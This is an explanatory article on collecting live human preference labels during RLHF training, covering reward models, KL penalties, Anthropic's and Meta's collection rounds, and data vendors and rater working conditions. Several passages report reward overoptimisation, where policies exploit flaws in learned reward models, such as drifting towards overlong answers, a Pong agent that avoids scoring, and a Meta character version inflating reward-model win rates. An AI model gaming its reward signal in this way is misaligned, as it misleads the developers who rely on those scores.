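# Collecting live human feedback while a model is being trained

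## From human comparisons to a trained model

Live collection of human feedback means asking people to judge a language model's answers while the model is still in training, and using those judgements in the same training run. It is one way to do reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In RLHF, the scores come indirectly from people's judgements.

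The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's ideas to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks, which learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games from people's choices between short video clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text.

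### One label

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A advises blotting the stain, rinsing with cold water and dabbing on a little wool detergent. Answer B sympathizes about the accident, then recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. A rater, a person paid to judge model outputs, reads both and picks A. The record of the prompt, the two answers and the choice is called a preference label.

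The label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. It is also purely relative. As Lambert points out in the chapter on preference data, the chosen answer may be wrong, as long as it is better than the other. Developers mostly ask for comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and in tests with synthetic labels, comparisons were almost as useful. The format varies. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers at a time, to spread the effort of reading the prompt. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but Anthropic kept only which answer was preferred for training.

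### From labels to scores

Thousands of such choices have to become something that can score an answer no rater has seen. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning equal to that answer's share of the two strengths combined. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes:

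P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If 80% of raters prefer the cold-water answer, then exp(-(r_A - r_B)) = 1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25, so the gap between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is zero for an even split and ln 9, or about 2.20, for 90%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change them, and a single score can't be interpreted by itself.

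A reward model is a network that produces these scores. Developers usually take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the labels. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22 if the rater chose A and 1.61 if the rater chose B. Fitting lowers the average loss. For a hundred labels on the jumper pair, split 80 to 20, the average is lowest when the two scores differ by 1.39.

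Hardly any pair gets a hundred labels, though. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one rater. The fitted gap for a pair therefore comes mostly from how raters judged other, similar answers. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) call the Bradley-Terry approach common and successful, but note that it was unclear why a model built for matches between players should work on comparisons this sparse.

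### The stable-preference assumption

The formula assumes that every label is a noisy reading of one stable preference. Lambert describes observed choices in this model as "a noisy reflection" of the underlying strengths. The model gives each answer one true score, which is the same for every rater and throughout collection, and treats disagreement as chance. Under this assumption, a label from one rater is interchangeable with a label that another rater gives three weeks later.

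Few specialists believe this literally. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after labelling, and that they depend on context and on how the interface frames the choice.

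Modellers can correct for some of this. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy cases. Liu and colleagues describe another correction, which multiplies the score gap by a number representing each rater's reliability. A rater with a multiplier of one half would pick the cold-water answer 67% of the time instead of 80%. Both corrections treat unreliability as fixed, so neither accounts for a rater who judges differently in week five than in week one.

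Developers check how much raters' preferences match by giving several raters the same items. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. When choosing among four options, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. They agreed with raters from their vendor, Scale AI, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% of the time on which continuation of a text was most positive.

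Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With chance agreement at 25%, those three figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.47, 0.28 and 0.17.

The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. Some versions count a rater who always scores one point lower than everyone else as disagreeing and others don't, so a reported value means little unless the version is given.

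### Training the policy

Once there is a reward model, people no longer have to judge every answer during training. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores that answer, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy slightly to favour answers that score well. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these trials for each model, while their summarisation models used only 60,000 human labels.

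Left alone, this process pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers have therefore usually subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity in training is

r(x, y) - β ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability of that answer under the current policy, and ρ(y|x) its probability under the starting model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant β sets the price. At β = 0.05, an answer that has become a thousand times likelier than it was at the start costs 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35 points. That is a quarter of the gap between the two jumper answers.

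A small β does little to keep the policy close to its starting point. The policy that maximises this quantity multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, the odds of the cold-water answer against the hot-wash answer rise fourfold. With β = 0.05, they rise by a factor of 4²⁰, about a trillion, so the policy's choice between them depends almost entirely on the scores.

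Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It is unclear how well this works. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty's strength in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that its effect resembled stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no such penalty.

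Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the labels without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely that answer is under the policy than under the starting model. Liu and colleagues note that DPO still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Human labels in 2026

The scores in this loop don't have to come from people. A second language model can compare the answers, a method known as AI feedback; Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. Or a program can check the answer by running tests on code or matching a mathematical result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and is hard to game. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly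 can't be checked this way, so questions of tone, clarity and judgement still depend on learned reward models and the labels used to train them.

It is hard to say how many of those labels still come from humans. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, but that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is unknown. Many newer teams skip human labels because of the cost. Much of the other human work that developers buy is now writing prompts and difficult tasks.

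### Why the reward model stops being reliable

Developers fit a reward model to labels on particular answers, typically ones the starting model gave. If the stain-removal answers in the data ran from two to eight sentences and raters tended to like the fuller ones, a reward model could fit those labels well by giving longer answers higher scores. The policy would then move towards forty-sentence answers, and its scores would keep going up, even though no rater saw answers that long and most would dislike them.

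Gao and colleagues measured this effect without paying for human labels. They used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score followed d(a - b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the smaller model's size and data. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b - 1), and the decline after the peak is called overoptimisation.

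Larger reward models and more labels both improved true scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 labels the reward models barely beat chance. The stand-in rater rated consistently, so none of the decline came from human inconsistency. Researchers still use stand-in raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, uses a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters.

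*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that even unlimited labels on the starting model's answers can yield the wrong reward model for answers produced later in training. A reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, so the one that fits best on the old answers generally won't fit best on the new ones.

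Their remedy gives extra weight to old labels on answers that the current policy would be likely to produce, so it needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, again with a large reward model as judge. Part of that gain comes from measuring the penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting can also do little when the old data contain hardly any answers like the current policy's.

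The direct remedy is to have people judge the new answers, which is the reason for collecting feedback live, though Ackermann and colleagues set this aside as costly and slow. Christiano and colleagues tested the alternative by gathering all their labels, which were simulated, at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on without end. They concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

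The difficulty remains when AI replaces the human raters. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small fixed model supplied the labels and became a worse match for the policy's answers as training went on.

### Offline, in rounds, or continuously

Offline collection is the simplest arrangement. Developers gather every label from the raters before they start the expensive computing needed to train against the reward model.

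Collecting feedback in batched rounds means repeating the whole cycle. In the formal version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round consists of sampling answers from the current policy, getting them labeled, refitting the reward model to all the labels so far, and updating the policy. The textbook version adds a single comparison per round, whereas a commercial round adds a large batch. According to Lambert, vendors typically deliver weekly.

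Fully online collection has no such breaks. In the system Christiano and colleagues built, the policy trained, raters compared clips, and the reward model learned from their choices, all at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar method on text and found that it helped with summaries but not with simpler style tasks.

Collecting labels in rounds and collecting them continuously both count as live, and both aim for on-policy labels, meaning labels on answers from the current model or a very recent version of it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that most published comparisons favour methods that keep generating new data over offline ones. Fresh answers may not explain the whole difference, since the paper's controlled experiments traced a substantial part of it to the use of an explicit reward model,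 which the usual offline methods lack. Some of the newer methods also take their preferences from another model, so their success is weaker evidence about what fresh human labels add.

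## How a round of live collection runs

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented cases of live collection, in which raters compared answers from an early 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant for helpfulness in three stages. They first made 44,000 comparisons on answers from the starting model. They made another 52,000 with rejection sampling, in which the model generated several answers (usually 16), a reward model trained on the first set of comparisons scored them, and the rater saw only the top scorer. The last 22,000 came from an online phase of about five weeks, during which Anthropic trained a new policy roughly every week and collected about 4,400 comparisons a week on its answers.

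Meta used a similar cycle on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes it for the company's chat model of the same name, and Llama 3 followed in 2024. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

### Choosing prompts

Raters for both Anthropic and Llama 2 wrote their own prompts. Anthropic's raters opened a chat, asked for help with any task that could be done in text, and carried on the conversation. Having raters write the prompts gives a lot of variety, but they may not ask for the same things as users. Anthropic discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this led experienced raters towards esoteric conversations.

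It also means that the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. That person may favour an answer that flatters the view in their own prompt, which Lambert lists as an open question inspired by John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper. Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would avoid this, but then nobody could hold a live conversation with the model.

The alternative is to take prompts from real use. Nie and colleagues filter logged conversations for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates, and then adjust the mix so that at least 10% of the sample is opening messages and no single character accounts for more than 3%.

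Meta asked Llama 2's raters to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. For Llama 3, it raised the difficulty as the model improved, targeting areas where the model lagged. Harder prompts keep exposing weaknesses, but they make rounds difficult to compare, because a drop in scores from one week to the next could come from a worse policy or a harder set of prompts.

### Serving models and showing answers

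The rater's message goes to one or more versions of the policy, which return two answers. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, and the reward model learns little from a choice between two near-identical answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic partly addressed this in the online phase, where they often served several snapshots at once, mixing different points in training and different weeks. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers from different model variants and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

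The drawback of this variety is that some labels in every round are on answers from older or differently trained models. These answers still count as on-policy in Lambert's loose sense, which includes answers from the whole current family of models.

A model's speed can also affect which answer raters choose. With rejection sampling, the system has to finish all the candidate answers before it can show one, so raters have to wait. When Anthropic tested such a model against a faster one, it showed neither answer until both were ready. Lambert says that people can also think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, and that the effect of small interface changes is not well studied.

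At Anthropic, a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The conversation continued from whichever answer the rater picked, so each choice shaped what the rater judged next. This caused trouble in a separate set of 44,000 comparisons on harmful requests, for which raters tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful answer. The conversations got steadily worse, so the model could learn what to avoid, but the data had hardly any examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request after the opening exchange. Many early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on their collection method and advised others to have raters pick the better answer.

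When Nie and colleagues have raters compare two versions of a model, they continue the chat from a randomly selected answer, regardless of which one the rater preferred.

### Recording the choice and its strength

Raters usually record which answer they prefer and how strongly. Anthropic told its raters to pick a button near the middle of the scale if two answers were equally good. It then threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

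Weak preferences may be less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time and were less consistent where they had first called an answer only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 79%.

Reward models do poorly on the same pairs. Touvron and colleagues asked Llama 2's raters to mark how strongly they preferred one answer on a four-level scale. The helpfulness reward model matched the raters' choice on 80.7% of pairs when they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7%, barely above chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

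Meta also tried to use the strength in training. It subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores, so that the loss for a label became

ln(1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected - m)))

In one version, the margin m was 1 for a significantly better answer and fell in steps to 0 for a negligible difference. The scores of the two jumper answers differ by 1.39. If the rater chose the cold-water answer, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.52, so fitting keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin improved average accuracy on helpfulness only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew, and discarded pairs that raters had marked as similar.

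Discarding close calls leaves cleaner labels. But a better policy produces more close calls, as Meta saw while developing Llama 2, so the developer discards a growing share of the labels it has paid for.

Some raters also rewrite answers. During Anthropic's online phase, some could edit one of the two answers, and the company stored the edit as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data. Llama 3's raters could edit the answer they had chosen or prompt the model to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers, from best to worst. An edit shows what a better answer looks like, but the policy may rarely write anything like it, because part of the text is the rater's.

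### Checking and delivery

Projects usually check raters by mixing in gold questions, which are test items with an answer agreed in advance, and by sending some items to several people. Bai and colleagues found these methods hard to apply to live conversations. Each rater had a different conversation, and those who picked difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Frequent updates to the models also made the comparisons "a moving target". The researchers had raters review one another's conversations, but the results were a poor guide to quality. They mostly spot-checked the raters' writing instead, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well.

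Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which is a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. Checking raters against one another doesn't catch the mistakes they share. For example, Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although the detailed instructions warned them that the model invents links.

Having more raters check each label doesn't always give a better reward model. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge the same pairs for how engaging the answers were. They fitted one reward model only to the pairs on which all three agreed, and another to every pair, using the label of one rater picked at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% without this training. The extra reviews brought no overall gain, though each label in the unanimous set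 may have been more useful, since that set was smaller.

The extra reviews did matter for testing, because the improvement hardly showed on test pairs with a single random label. On those pairs, the same kind of reward model scored 59% to 60% whether or not it had been trained on the new labels. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement among reviewers than judging engagement does.

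The labels then go to the developer, who cleans them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Nie and colleagues also filter out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward those features. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each Llama 2 batch for testing. A batch can arrive before the developer is ready for it, and Lambert warns that labels which don't fit smoothly into the existing training code often become outdated and are wasted.

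### Refitting the reward model

Anthropic mixed each week's labels with all the earlier ones and trained new reward models on the combined data. Meta also pooled old and new labels for Llama 2 and added public preference datasets.

Nie and colleagues found that a reward model can be much less accurate on labels newer than its training data. A reward model trained on labels up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. Adding the October labels to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%. These figures are for labels on stored conversations. In October conversations where raters chatted with the model live, the September reward model predicted 50.3% of choices correctly, no better than chance.

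Later rounds followed the same pattern, with accuracy on unseen batches between 50% and 62%. Adding new labels caused little or no loss of accuracy on the old ones. But the prompts and rating questions changed between batches along with the policy. The prompts came from newer traffic, and Meta adjusted the questions it asked raters as the product gained features such as image generation. The figures therefore show that reward models need fresh labels, but not how much of that need comes from changes in the policy.

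### Training and serving the next policy

The policy now trains against the refitted reward model, which requires prompts but no new labels. Before the online phase, Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its raters' conversations and 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate good human prompts.

In a conversation, the prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, so prompts can go out of date too. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions, and tested both with real users. The copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, and 1.6% better on breadth, which measures how regularly users engage at all.

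Training can also overoptimise for the reward model. On user traffic, the reward model preferred answers from version 12 of Meta's characters to those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with a typical 50% to 65% for earlier successful versions. On internal test conversations, it preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The team interpreted these results as overoptimisation and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

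A new policy can also lose skills the old one had. Llama 2's third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from the second version, and fixed the problem by also training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

Before relying on the new policy, the developer has to check whether people prefer it. Anthropic had raters compare snapshots directly and found that the reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the raters' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the raters judged conversations that the competing snapshots had written themselves. The rest may come from errors in the reward model's scores, or from the difficulty of adding up score differences across several pairs of models.

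Meta checked for regressions by showing raters responses from the old and new versions of Llama 2 side by side in the next week's collection. This compared the two versions on new prompts without extra rating work, and the raters' choices became labels for the next round.

### What the online phase achieved

Anthropic's final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, matched raters' choices on 74% of test pairs from the starting model, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the online phase. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a good sign, because as answers improve, the two in a pair get closer in quality and the rater's choice gets harder to predict. The reward model also gave the online answers the highest scores, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because the policies that wrote them had trained against earlier reward models of the same kind. The online set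 was also the smallest, so the reward model had fewer such answers to learn from. It's unclear from the three percentages alone whether the reward model was becoming less reliable on the newest answers.

Raters clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to those trained without it. But the online data included about 20% more labels, and the online policies were trained with better settings, so Anthropic ran a controlled test. It trained one policy on the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. It trained both with the same settings and only for helpfulness. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

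This is good evidence that labels on better models' answers are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's answers. It is weaker evidence for live collection. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs only one refitted reward model and no weekly updates, and Anthropic didn't test a mixture without the online third. The two policies also trained on different prompts, since each used the prompts from its own comparisons. Anthropic's pool of raters also changed during the project.

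### Longer schedules at Meta

Meta collected 1,418,091 helpfulness and safety comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, which is more than eleven times as many as Anthropic collected in its whole online phase. The batches grew because Meta added raters and because raters got faster with practice. As a result, almost a third of the labels came from the last two weeks and only 6% from the first four, so a reward model fitted to the whole collection reflects the later raters and later models much more than the earlier ones.

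Meta updated the policy less often than it received labels, training five successive versions with human feedback, or about one for every three batches. Through the fourth version, it had the largest model write many answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward score, without using PPO.

Llama 3 went through six rounds, and Meta used old labels differently for the reward model and the policy. It trained the reward model on all the available preference data except pairs of answers that raters had marked as similar. It trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the latest batches, because those answers were closest to what the current policy would write. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

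Llama 2's reward models were still getting more accurate with additional labels when collection ended. This supports collecting more data, but it is little evidence of whether collecting it in rounds helps, because the models improved, the prompts got harder and the batches grew at the same time. Anthropic's test with equal-sized datasets was much smaller, but it provides better evidence about the value of rounds.

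### What developers publish now

In 2022, Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with a detailed account of how raters produced them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has published all of its human preference data with an account of how it collected the data. The biggest recent releases of preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown, so nobody outside the companies can say how much those models depend on rounds like Anthropic's.

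Even developers who describe their methods vary in how much detail they give. Meta gave the number of comparisons in every Llama 2 batch. For Llama 3, it gave percentages instead: 82% of the comparisons were general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% multilingual.

Little has been published about how these rounds run, but *CharacterFlywheel* is a recent exception. It covers 15 versions from January 2024 to April 2025, and reports how each reward model did on later batches and what went wrong with version 12. Meta designed the characters in the paper to keep people chatting, and started from Llama 3.1, so the paper may not reflect how companies train general assistants in late 2026.

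## What data vendors do

Anthropic recruited its own raters through two online freelance marketplaces. Many developers instead use a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters and sells their labels. Google had set aside $200 million for human-labelled data from one vendor, Scale AI, in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. Neither figure is for preference labels alone, since vendors also sell written answers, test questions and practice tasks for models.

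### What a contract buys

Lambert describes buying preference labels, using a fairly small contract of about $500,000 as his example. This is one practitioner's account of a fast-changing market, and larger contracts can work very differently.

The developer first has to find a vendor that will take the job. Vendors can't organize enough people to meet demand, so they favour customers with big budgets or well-known names. Vendors give some of these customers a discount on their first batches, while a newcomer may struggle to get labels quickly. The developer and vendor then agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. For the two jumper answers, the instructions might have to specify how much a sympathetic tone can make up for bad washing advice.

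The developer also has to reserve the raters' time, weeks ahead for subjects in high demand such as mathematics and coding. Lambert compares vendors' workforce planning to how AI labs schedule big jobs on their computing clusters. A developer that decides its model needs two more weeks of training before anyone rates it can't always postpone the rating, since the vendor may have committed the same people to another customer.

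Labels arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, when the developer reviews the labels and works with the vendor to narrow down what they want. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. By week four or five, the developer hopes to see the labels improving the model.

This leaves little time for live collection. If the six batches are equal, each costs about $83,000. If the first two are unusable, the other four effectively cost $125,000 each. The developer can update the policy after each usable batch, but raters can judge only the updates made after weeks three, four and five, and only if the developer finishes each one before the next batch begins.

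Lambert says that teams new to live feedback can reach the last weeks of collection without any real gains on their tests, and then have to keep collecting labels from "endpoints they aren't confident in". An endpoint is the running copy of a model that the raters' interface connects to. The labels may be good judgements of the answers the raters saw, but those answers come from a model that the developer may be about to replace.

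Slow processing also makes it harder to fix the labels. The vendor needs to know which labels were useful before it can correct its raters, but a developer that takes a month to test a batch can't tell the vendor until most of the contract is over. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never reached a final model, and treats this as a normal cost.

He reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contract terms also often forbid customers from openly releasing what they make with the data, which may be one reason so little human preference data from recent models is public.

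### Recruitment and screening

Anthropic's selection process for workers is unusually well documented. The company first invited workers in the United States who held the "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues also tried the general and international MTurk population and found the data considerably worse, though they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

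They then reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated for the rest of the project. They chose these workers for their output and the quality of their writing, and didn't require their choices between answers to match anyone else's. A reward model trained on the data at that stage would have learned mostly the preferences of about 20 people.

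Newer vendors recruit people for their credentials. Mercor started as a hiring platform in 2023 and moved into training data when AI developers began asking it to find professionals. By February 2026 it was paying around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

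凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) appears to be a translation of reporting by Josh Dzieza for The Verge. It follows one of Mercor's recruits, a content marketer who had lost her work to AI and is given the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her detailed questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Her managers called the developer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the work was for.

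Keeping the client secret protects the developer's plans, but when the instructions don't cover a case, raters have to guess what the product is and who will use it. For example, a blunt answer might suit a coding tool but not a tutor.

An interview and a CV can show that someone knows tax law, but not whether they will read both answers to the end or mark down a fluent answer for a small mistake. Anthropic's spot-checks of raters' writing didn't show this either.

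Pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reposts a press report, gives $250 an hour for a dermatologist. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with thousands of raters in the United States, paid $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism, which drew on a Guardian investigation.

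The highest rates are poor evidence about preference labels, because much expert work doesn't involve them. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Developers can use such lists to grade a model's answers automatically, and 凤凰网 puts the industry's total spending on them in the billions of dollars. This work also affects training, but it doesn't require anyone to choose between two answers from the current policy.

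### Pay by the task or by the hour

A rater who earns $1 per comparison and spends four minutes on each makes $15 an hour. A rater who spends two more minutes on each to check facts makes $10 an hour, a third less, and nobody may notice the extra care. Hourly pay removes that penalty, but raters also earn the same for slow, inattentive work, so the vendor needs another way to make sure it gets enough labels.

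Anthropic hired mostly through MTurk, where workers earn by the task, but also through Upwork, a freelance site where it could easily pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on sites like Upwork, but MTurk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the datasets.

One would expect this from the incentives, but the comparison wasn't an experiment. The two sites attract different people and differ in more than how they pay. The researchers were also describing the quality of the conversations, which is weak evidence of whether the choices between answers were more accurate. The figures do show that the faster group ends up with most of the influence. A rater who works twice as fast has twice the weight if each label counts equally in fitting the reward model.

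Paying by the task also makes a rater's income depend on the model's speed, which mattered once Anthropic's raters started using the slower rejection-sampling models. In the example above, an extra minute of waiting would cut the careful rater's pay from $10 an hour to about $8.60. Anthropic's raters could report the problem in a shared Slack channel, and the company raised their pay. If they had been unable to complain, they would have had a reason to rush through comparisons of the answers that Anthropic most wanted people to judge.

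### Time limits and waiting

Employers who pay by the hour often set a target time for each task. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. More than half of those with a target time said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they didn't have enough training.

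About two thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435. Adding eight unpaid hours would lower the hourly pay to about $11.80.

Unpaid waiting may help explain why so many people work on tasks they aren't trained for. Someone who has waited all morning has a strong reason to accept a task comparing two answers about pension law, even if they know nothing about pensions. The target time then discourages them from looking anything up.

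A union of Alphabet workers and an advocacy group ran the survey, recruiting people through social media and worker networks. Workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included search raters and internet safety evaluators as well as people who judge chatbots. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist in the industry, but weak evidence of how common they are among people who produce preference labels. It also records what workers said about their accuracy and doesn't measure how accurate their labels were.

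The same caution applies to a case reported in Futurism, where a rater working on Google's AI described pressure to work faster on medical subjects such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The rater was editing text, so haste might cause mistakes other than choosing the wrong one of two answers.

### Dismissal and silence

Vendors can usually drop a rater quickly. About a fifth of the workers in the union survey were independent contractors, who lack many of the legal protections that American employees have. Survey respondents had been in their current job for a median of one year.

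Raters don't always know what will get them dismissed. According to an extract from Dzieza's feature on Longreads, doing well depends partly on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". For a rater who doesn't know the metrics, the safest guess is that the vendor counts whatever is easy to count, such as hours logged and tasks finished. Spending ten minutes on a hard pair might improve the label but still make the rater look idle.

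Fear of dismissal can also stop raters from reporting problems. In February, Fortune (2025) covered a union complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced workers on Google's AI who were discussing their pay. One of them, Ricardo Levario, who led a team of "super-raters", said the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Earlier, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quoted a contractor who said that people were scared and that this was bad for quality and teamwork.

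These are workers' accounts, and nobody appears to have tested whether vendors where raters speak freely produce better labels. It is plausible that they do, because raters are often the first to notice that an instruction makes no sense or that the interface has broken, as Anthropic's were when its model slowed down.

### Customers leaving Scale AI

A vendor's biggest customers compete with one another, and their orders can reveal what they are working on. For example, a sudden order for comparisons of legal answers suggests that a developer is planning a legal product or that its model is weak at law.

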